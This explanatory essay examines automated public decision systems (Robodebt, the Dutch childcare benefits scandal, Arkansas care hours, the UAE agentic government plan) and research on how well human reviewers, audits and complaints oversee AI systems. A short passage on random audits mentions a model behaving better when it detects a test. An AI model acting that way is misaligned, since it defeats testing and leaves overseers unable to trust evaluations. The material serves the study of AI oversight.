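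It took longer still to establish who had known the scheme was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The public inquiry then disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation to settle a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

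### A missing signature in the Netherlands

In an April 2026 commentary, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, blame a self-learning system for false accusations of benefit fraud against about 35,000 Dutch families in 2021. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes events that had largely ended by 2019 and in which the algorithm played a smaller part than the commentary claims.

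The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators to pick out applications for officials to check by hand. An "all or nothing" rule, not the model, determined how much parents had to repay. Under that rule, a single missing signature could cost a parent the whole year's allowance.

Suppose a mother received €12,000 in childcare allowance and failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare bill. The tax office would demand the full €12,000 back. If it thought she had acted with malice or gross negligence, it would also refuse her a personal repayment plan, and she would have to repay €500 a month for two years. Parents with low incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

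The tax office came to suspect some parents without using the model. From 2013, a special team investigated childcare providers, and the tax office stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a provider it suspected. Senior officials assumed that 80 per cent of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, but they had no data to support this. In the CAF 11 case, the tax office stopped parents' payments even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

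No law explicitly required the "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the tax office could reduce an allowance in proportion to the error and judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading could also be defended. The tax office chose the strict reading and defended it in court. After the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, let the practice stand, officials told the responsible minister that he had no other legal option. In Australia, the Ombudsman's report also failed to stop the scheme there and was likewise used to justify continuing it.

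Ministers received warnings. In 2013 officials described full repayment as a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. In late 2014 the tax office proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs did not want a change, and the proposal went no further. The National Ombudsman exposed the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case in August 2017. A month later the junior finance minister told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. Nobody had shown him an internal memo from March 2017 describing the tax office's errors and arguing for compensation.

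His successor did not grasp the scale of the problem until June 2019. That October the Council of State abandoned the strict reading, and in December the government introduced proportionate repayments, ten years after its lawyer had said it could.

Parents knew how much they had to repay, but they had trouble finding out why. The tax office explained its decisions poorly and took far too long to handle objections. The people who reviewed an objection were not independent of the official who had made the original decision. The inquiry also found that the government supplied incomplete information in court cases.

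The discrimination came to light separately. In May 2019, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported that the privacy regulator was looking into the tax office's use of dual nationality, according to DutchNews' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). The regulator found that in May 2018 the tax office still had a second nationality on file for more than 1.4 million people, over four years after it should have deleted the information, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It also found that the self-learning model had used applicants' nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

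The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or other action, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports.

The tax office also kept a blacklist of 270,000 people and did not tell them they were on it, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*. This was a wider scandal, and DutchNews (2022) notes that only some of the childcare parents were on the list. (Techzine gives the fine for it as €3.7 billion, but it was €3.7 million.)

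A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people. It warned that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place.

### Fewer hours of care in Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to assess how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with a program that sorted people into groups based on their answers to an assessment, and each group received a set number of hours. In the resulting lawsuit, summarised in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), residents with profound physical disabilities alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half.

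These residents could see that they had lost hours of care, but finding out why was harder because no nurse had made the decision. Arkansas held no public inquiry like those in Australia and the Netherlands, so much less is known about what its officials expected the program to do.

The residents challenged the rule that had introduced the algorithm. A judge temporarily stopped the state from reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in November 2017. Both courts could rule on the grounds that the residents would probably win their case and that losing care in the meantime would do them irreparable harm, without working out how the algorithm had calculated anyone's hours.

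The Arkansas Supreme Court also held that the residents did not have to go through the department's own appeals before asking a court to judge the rule, so they could challenge the method directly. In Australia, people who won their appeals had their own debts corrected, but the method stayed in use.

The November 2017 ruling came from a state court and rested on the narrower grounds described above, although Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a federal court called the algorithm "wildly irrational". They also write that not even its creators could fully explain it.

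### Simple rules and learned ones

Robodebt involved no machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that it was not technically an AI system. In Müller's terms, its opacity was shallow, because the government knew how the scheme worked and could have told people. The Arkansas program also followed fixed rules, which the state could have published. Many residents would have needed an expert to understand the rules, so the program also fits what Burrell describes as opacity from a lack of technical skill.

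Only the Dutch model learned from data, and it may have been opaque even to the officials who used it. The regulator still found discrimination by examining what information went into the model, and the human rights institute found it by comparing how the tax office had treated different groups of parents. Neither check required tracing the model's internal steps, but both required the tax office's data, so a parent could not have done them. The "all or nothing" rule did not involve machine learning, so making the model fully transparent would not have removed it.

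Machine learning can make errors in automated decisions harder to prove. Robodebt had a simple flaw: it treated an annual average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The welfare body, the tribunal members and the law firm all saw this without access to the software. If the government had used a learned model to estimate each fortnight's income, critics could have made the same legal objection, but they would have found it much harder to show that the estimates were wrong. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) adds that learned algorithms tend to behave less predictably than programmed ones and to inherit biases from their data.

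Buying a system from a company can add another obstacle. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* distinguishes opacity caused by the technology from opacity caused by law and procurement. US freedom of information law does not directly cover the companies that supply government, and they can often protect their software as a trade secret. A government that uses a company's system may therefore be unable to disclose the kind of information that Australia chose to withhold.

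### Half a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger project. The country plans to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, and to redesign policies and procedures around what AI can do, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

Computer Weekly reports that the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, called AI an "executive partner" that would improve services, speed up decisions and raise efficiency. He also promised that people would come first. Industry experts interviewed for *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) expect faster and more predictable government to give the country an economic advantage. Speed could also help people in difficulty. Dutch parents waited far too long for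 answers to their objections, and an AI agent that could read the Australian student's payslips might have spared her the debt.

Accounts of the safeguards are hard to reconcile. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* says that the systems will execute decisions "without human intervention". Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) says that the project's stated principle in August was "human leads, AI enables". Both could be true if people set the goals and agents handle the cases, but someone whose benefit an agent has stopped would want to know whether an official can restore it.

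The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian inquiry, recommended providing a clear route to a review, explaining in plain language how automated processes work, and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions.

The UAE has spent the months since the announcement preparing. Sheikh Mohammed reviewed progress on 12 May, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* describes a workshop that officials held on the technology and data the agents will need. On 9 August more than 100 federal officials met to launch the project's strategic workstream, which Noqta says covers seven areas of governance. These steps don't yet show how the agents will treat the people who depend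 on them.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps hides the cause, and that citizens have to prove their innocence. Robodebt supports their points about scale and the burden of proof. Under it, the Australian government went from investigating about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 notices a week. The older cases are weaker evidence that automation hides the cause of a mistake, because officials in Australia and the Netherlands knew the rule that caused most of the harm.

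The critics also object to judging ministries by how fast they adopt AI. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) confirms that federal bodies will face such an assessment. This is worrying because Australia's government launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating its pilot.

Journalists, courts, members of parliament and public inquiries all helped to end the Australian and Dutch schemes, though slowly. The UAE has courts, but its Federal National Council is largely advisory and the law restricts what the press can publish about the government. People there would have fewer ways to expose a harmful system, whether it was simple or complicated.

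Sun thought the main message of the Australian inquiry was that a human should have been "in the loop". In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) doubts that this is enough, because the person often arrives after others have chosen the system's goals and data. He proposes that governments set limits before they deploy a system, including conditions under which it must stop and refer a case to a person. The Dutch scandal supports his doubt, since officials checked the flagged applications by hand and still applied the "all or nothing" rule. Checking the arithmetic on the Australian student's bill would not have exposed the error either, because A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500.

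## Does a human reviewer keep control of an AI system's decisions?

A *human reviewer* checks an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Examples include the official who compared the council's summary with fifty comments and the Dutch officials who looked through flagged applications by hand. Having this job doesn't guarantee any control over the result. To correct a mistake, a reviewer has to notice it, know the right answer, have the time and authority to change the output, and then change it.

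A reviewer corrects an error only if all these conditions hold, so their rates multiply. For example, she might notice 70 per cent of a system's errors and know the right answer for 80 per cent of those. She might have the time and authority to step in on 90 per cent of the errors she knows how to correct, and act on 80 per cent of those. She would then correct only about 40 per cent of all the errors (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8), despite doing fairly well at every step.

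An organisation can often work out in advance whether it has allowed enough time for review. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a comment from at least one of the twenty night workers, the official would have had to read about 280 comments instead of fifty. At a minute each, that would have taken nearly five hours. She would still have had to notice that the summary left the night workers out.

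Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, similarly say that people who supervise AI agents need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. A pause button is little use to supervisors who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that the companies behind the agents they observed concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

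### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

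Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. That is a modest demand, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The Article sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but this open-ended exemption doesn't cover systems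 for public authorities. A company that starts using a résumé screener in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 14's standard for that system.

### Five out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment on automation bias with 1,339 Greek teachers, who had everything they needed to correct a wrong mark. The researchers showed each teacher a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which answers were right, and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers out of five, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had.

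They then measured the *grading fairness gap*, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI system" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI system left more of the unfairness in place. The two averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent, before any adjustment. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the true effect could be fairly small or more than a third of the gap. When the mark was too lenient, the label made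 no detectable difference.

Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place if the mark was too harsh, and almost two thirds if it was too lenient. The label was therefore not the main reason they failed to correct the error. They could have found the right mark by counting. Real grading is harder, but teachers may also take more care over a real pupil's work than over one survey exercise.

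The label influenced the teachers even though, when asked afterwards, they were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils and doubted that it would be ethical. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups are uncertain.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result by saying that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The paper's evidence for this is mixed. Its statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI system was capable, but it also reports that teachers rated the supposed colleague as more capable than the AI system in both versions of the task.

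### When the reviewer knows less than the machine

Reviewers often have to check answers that they could not have produced themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw the answer given by GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and estimated again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final judgement. Half also had a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

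GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were right on 74 per cent, or 73 per cent if they had the list. On average, they would have scored at least as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without checking them.

On the 12 questions that the model got wrong, participants' confidence in its answer went up after they did their research. Their notes suggest this happened because many found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for it. But someone who knows no surgery may find nothing because she doesn't know where to look. Experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions in the model's list for these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

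The research had some value, since participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But the difference was too small to make them more accurate than the model.

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging: people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. They suspect that participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

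Overriding a model only when the reviewer knows the answer can look like good oversight. If a reviewer knows the answers to 30 per cent of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, she gets 65 per cent right alone. If she replaces her guesses with the answers of a model that is right 75 per cent of the time on every kind of question, she gets 82.5 per cent right, without having to judge the model's arguments. But if a better model knows everything she knows, she will never correct it, however carefully she follows the same strategy.

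Professional training may not stop reviewers from accepting an AI system's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether they would give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians trusted the classification, even though they had enough information to see that it was wrong. In one of the two experiments, the treatment didn't work at all, and they didn't notice that either. A University of Pennsylvania study of 1,372 people suggests that the general public does no better. Orland (2026) reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73 per cent of the time and overruled it about 20 per cent of the time.

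Reviewers can also trust an AI system too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Yet they also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A manager who responded to automation bias by telling reviewers to trust the system less could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

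### Advice that discriminates

A reviewer may not be able to see discrimination in any single case. If an AI system recommends interviews for 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 equally qualified women, a recruiter who looks at one applicant at a time may find every recommendation reasonable. She would have to compare the two groups to notice the difference.

In a European Commission experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Fair advice reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't remove the influence of their own prejudices. The fairness of the decisions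 therefore depended more on the system's design than on the professionals' scrutiny of it. Interviews and workshops also showed that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

In a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés with and without simulated AI advice. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one group, they also favoured that group, in some cases up to 90 per cent of the time.

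Human reviewers sometimes choose not to learn why an AI system made a recommendation. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and review real requests for $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system that predicted who would fail to repay. Participants could ask why the system rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Rand (2026) writes in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that they often chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. Those bonuses in effect paid them to ignore information that was available and that they had time to consider.

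### When the AI gives its reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI system's explanations can make reviewers more likely to follow its recommendations without making their decisions more accurate. In the study, 228 people screened 48 real proposals from a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social projects. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go through to the next round. The screeners had no help for some decisions, saw a GPT-4 recommendation for others, and saw a recommendation with written reasons for the rest.

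Screeners who had AI help were 19 per cent more likely to decide as the AI recommended. Adding written reasons made them follow the recommendation even more often, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that giving reasons made no difference to whether screeners followed the AI when it recommended rejecting a proposal on objective criteria, which they could check against facts. On subjective criteria, which were harder to check, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. The 72 experts among the screeners were as susceptible as everyone else.

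The versions of the paper differ on whether giving reasons cancelled out the benefit of the AI's advice. In the 2025 conference version, the advice improved screeners' decisions with or without reasons. In a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendation without reasons improved them. With reasons, screeners rejected many more proposals that an expert panel would have let through. The experiment judged decisions against the panel's, so it can't show whether any of those projects would have succeeded.

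GPT-4's reasons, like other explanations that language models give of their own output, made a plausible case for the recommendation but did not show how the model reached it. A screener who reads them may feel that she understands the decision while having less influence on it than before. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) also found that written explanations from a language model made people rely on it more, even when it was wrong, and did not improve their accuracy.

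### When errors become rare

As an AI system improves, fewer errors reach its reviewer, but she also has less reason to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them.

The bonus needed to motivate a reviewer to check cases properly can grow as an AI system becomes more accurate. Suppose a proper check takes £2 worth of her effort and always finds an error if there is one, and her employer rewards her only for errors she finds. If the system is wrong in one case out of 20, she has to check 20 cases on average to find an error, so the bonus has to be just over £40 to make the work worthwhile. If the system is wrong in one case out of 1,000, the bonus has to be more than £2,000. Without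 it, her best course is to approve everything, and she will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The employer could plant known errors among the cases, which would make errors less rare and show how many she misses.

Developers also have technical methods for overseeing AI systems. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute concluded in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that these methods largely work well today but depend on conditions that are likely to erode.

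### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Having someone to blame protects the system's reputation and the organisation that built or bought it.

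Passi and Singh think that people who supervise AI agents are at particular risk of becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. They describe a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents sent one another 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A person would need about half an hour to read them, and might still not learn why the agents had chosen one approach over another. If an employer gives someone ten such tasks an hour and holds her responsible for the answers, she can be blamed for mistakes she had no time to find.

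Not every reviewer who misses an error has this excuse. The Greek teachers had a list of the right answers and were completely free to change the mark, so it would be reasonable to hold them partly responsible for a harsh mark they let stand. The town official had neither the time nor the means to check the summary properly. If a night worker lost her bus because of the summary, more of the blame would belong to whoever set the timetable for the review and decided that a sample of fifty was enough. Passi and Singh similarly want organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, expertise and authority to do it, and want the companies that build agents to provide usable records.

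### Where review has worked

People do catch AI errors in the right conditions. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its answer was within the accepted range, but when the researchers checked its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

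These reviewers knew the correct method, had a record of what the agent had done and took the time to read it. Their job was to test agents, so they also expected to find faults. For another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. He could then see quickly whether the data still looked like a walking fly, without following everything the agent did. But an error that shifted every label by one video frame could still leave the plot looking normal.

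It also matters whether the person or the AI system is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination usually did better than either when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI system was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so there are probably fewer tasks now on which an ordinary reviewer is better than the AI system.

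In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams assess whether published social science results could be reproduced. People with AI assistance did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

A common suggestion is to have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Recchia's participants did this for every question but still became more confident in wrong answers. They knew too little about surgery or Lojban to have good reason to defend their first judgements. The method seems more promising for reviewers who know the subject.

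More active reviewers may also do better at keeping control. In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues tracked the screeners' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the AI had given reasons. Closer engagement may have made them sceptical, or people who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to find support for their view.

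A reviewer can also contribute information that the AI system never had. Many of the Greek teachers who added comments at the end of the survey worried that AI would overlook a pupil's circumstances, and one asked whether it could take account of an absence through illness. A teacher who knows that a pupil missed a month of lessons has a reason to reconsider the mark, and no system could find that reason in the exercise itself.

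## What control is possible without understanding the system?

People control many things they don't understand. Few drivers, for example, could explain how an engine works. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a pupil missed a month of lessons can correct an AI system's mark without knowing how the system produced it. But this control has a limit, which depends on how many things can go wrong and how many different responses people have.

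### Eight delays and two responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out this limit, the *law of requisite variety*, in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He described it as a game in which a controller sees which of several possible disturbances has occurred and chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that if the controller always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

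Suppose eight kinds of disturbance can delay an evening bus, by 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 minutes. The dispatcher can either do nothing or tell the driver to skip a loop of the route, which saves 5 minutes. She wants the bus to arrive at as few different times as possible. If the driver skips the loop after a 10-minute delay but not after a 5-minute one, the bus is 5 minutes late in both cases. Pairing the other delays in the same way reduces the eight possible arrival times to four: 5, 15, 25 and 35 minutes late.

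She can't do better than that. Each arrival time occurs at most once under each response, so with two responses, a single arrival time can cover at most two of the eight disturbances, and there must be at least four arrival times. In general, with D disturbances and R responses, there are at least D/R outcomes.

The dispatcher needs to know how long the delay will be, but she doesn't need to understand engines or roadworks. If she hears only "short" or "long" over the radio, she can match at most two responses to what she hears. At least four arrival times will still be possible, even if she has eight ways of saving time.

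But she doesn't need to know what went wrong if her response has the same result in every case. Cancelling the bus, for example, leads to one outcome under all eight disturbances. Ashby allowed for such responses. If one response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls to D/(kR). Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is normally enough to find food and avoid poison.

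People often have few ways to respond to an AI system. For example, a council that can only keep a language model or switch it off has to give up the model to avoid its mistakes. Finer control requires more possible responses and enough information to choose between them, but that information doesn't have to come from inside the model.

### Deciding before the system starts

People can limit what may go wrong by deciding in advance what a system is for and what it must not do. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies decisions in an AI system's development that the public could take part in. The first is whether to build the system for its intended purpose at all. Later ones include which data to collect, how to settle disagreements between the people who label it, what type of model to use and what to reward in training.

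Most people can't compare types of model, but they may care about properties that depend on the type chosen, such as fairness or environmental impact. Bachmann and colleagues expect that people would need to discuss such decisions first, or have organisations with technical expertise represent them. The researchers also think the problem of collective control would exist even if AI models were not black boxes, because a few people in a company would still make most of the choices.

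To set useful rules, people need to know that someone is planning a system and have enough pattern knowledge to predict what kinds of mistakes it will make. Suppose the town requires its model to put at least 95 per cent of residents' comments under the right theme. The twenty night workers wrote 1 per cent of the 2,000 comments, so the model could misplace all of theirs and still score 99 per cent. Someone who knows that language models tend to drop rare points might instead require the summary to mention every concern that at least ten residents raised.

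Rules fail in situations nobody anticipated, and they can also fail when a supplier updates the model. Caputo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that an update can amend a rule in practice while its wording stays the same. If a new version of a model refuses many more disability claims, the agency has in effect changed who qualifies. He proposes that US agencies be required to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update significantly changes the results, the reasons behind them or the people affected. A council that uses a model to summarize public comments could apply the same idea by running the same old set of comments through every new version. It would see whether the summary had changed, though it might not learn why.

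### What 150 cases can reveal

An auditor can measure how often a system makes mistakes without knowing why it makes them. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide a million claims a year. The auditor picks 150 of these claims at random and works out the right answer to each. If the system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 150 were decided correctly is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent.

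If the system gets only 1 claim in 10,000 wrong, it still harms 100 people a year, but her chance of finding an error is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. She would need to check about 30,000 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

She can do much better if she knows whom the errors affect. If all 100 errors fall on night workers, who make 1 per cent of the claims, the system gets 1 per cent of their claims wrong. If she thought to check night workers separately, a sample of 150 of their claims would have a 78 per cent chance of including an error.

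These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error she sees, and the experiments with human reviewers give reason to doubt that she will. If she recognises only 70 per cent of them, her chance of detecting the 2 per cent error rate falls from 95 to 88 per cent. She also needs to check decisions against the right standard. Robodebt's sums were correct by the government's own formula, so checking them against that formula would not have revealed the problem.

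Random audits have an advantage over tests before release because the auditor chooses cases after the system has decided them. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can't predict which of its real decisions the auditor will pick.

An audit's usefulness also depends on who does it. Caputo warns that an agency's internal auditors may share the blind spots of the team they are checking. He would add outside auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office, and a central body to examine the systems with the greatest impact. He would also audit the human reviewers. An official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrules one, is probably not reviewing them.

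### Police patrols and fire alarms

People affected by a system can report problems that an auditor would miss. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. As MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes summarise them, *police patrol* oversight is active and centralised, with Congress reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In *fire alarm* oversight, Congress enables citizens and interest groups to do the monitoring by giving them access to information, letting them challenge decisions in court and making it easier for them to act together.

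Patrols are expensive and take up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that when Congress seemed to neglect oversight, it might sensibly be relying on alarms. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who expect expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a decision means abandoning it, and scholars who trust oversight to prevent this. More recently, Kamarck's *A Congressional Oversight Office* has argued that political polarisation has led Congress to largely give up routine patrols, which leaves it more dependent on alarms.

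Alarms are better than audits at finding rare errors that people notice. In the benefits office, an auditor checking 150 cases would almost certainly miss the 100 wrong decisions. But if one in ten of the people harmed complained, the office would receive ten complaints. Someone whose payments stop notices, even if she has never heard of the AI system.

The method fails when victims don't know that an error affected them, as with the cleaner and many rejected job applicants. An audit may still catch such errors if they are common. Both methods will probably miss errors that are rare and that the people harmed don't know about.

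Organisations can make some of these errors visible. Caputo suggests that instead of sending a form letter, an agency could use AI to tell each claimant why it refused their claim and what evidence would change the result. The claimant could then see whether the agency had overlooked a document they had sent. This would help only if the explanation gave the real reason.

Complaints also need someone to act on them. People complained about Robodebt for years while the government defended it. AI could worsen this problem by making complaints almost effortless to write. If ten of 50 complaints are justified, an official may investigate all 50 and find them, but she is unlikely to investigate 5,000 to find the same ten. For mass comments on proposed rules, Caputo suggests checking that each comes from a real person. Officials would count identical letters to gauge how many people share a view,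 but would not treat each one as separate evidence.

### Judging a government by its results

Elections seem to require even less knowledge. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1981 that voters can judge a government by how their lives have changed under it. They don't need to know its policies, let alone how its AI systems work. If things have gone badly, they can vote it out, and a government that expects this has a reason to find out which of its systems do harm.

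Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters can do this well. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they present evidence that Americans judge presidents mainly by how incomes grew shortly before the election, and largely ignore the earlier years. They also find that voters punish governments for events that no government controls. They estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. In their best-known example, shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points.

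The shark example is the weakest part of their case. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined fatal shark attacks throughout US history and found little evidence that such attacks affect presidential elections. The evidence that voters have short memories doesn't depend on the shark example.

Even voters with perfect memories would often misjudge their government's competence. Suppose a competent government produces a good year 60 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 40 per cent of the time. A voter who judges only by the last year will be right 60 per cent of the time. If she judges by whether most of the last five years were good, she will be right 68 per cent of the time.

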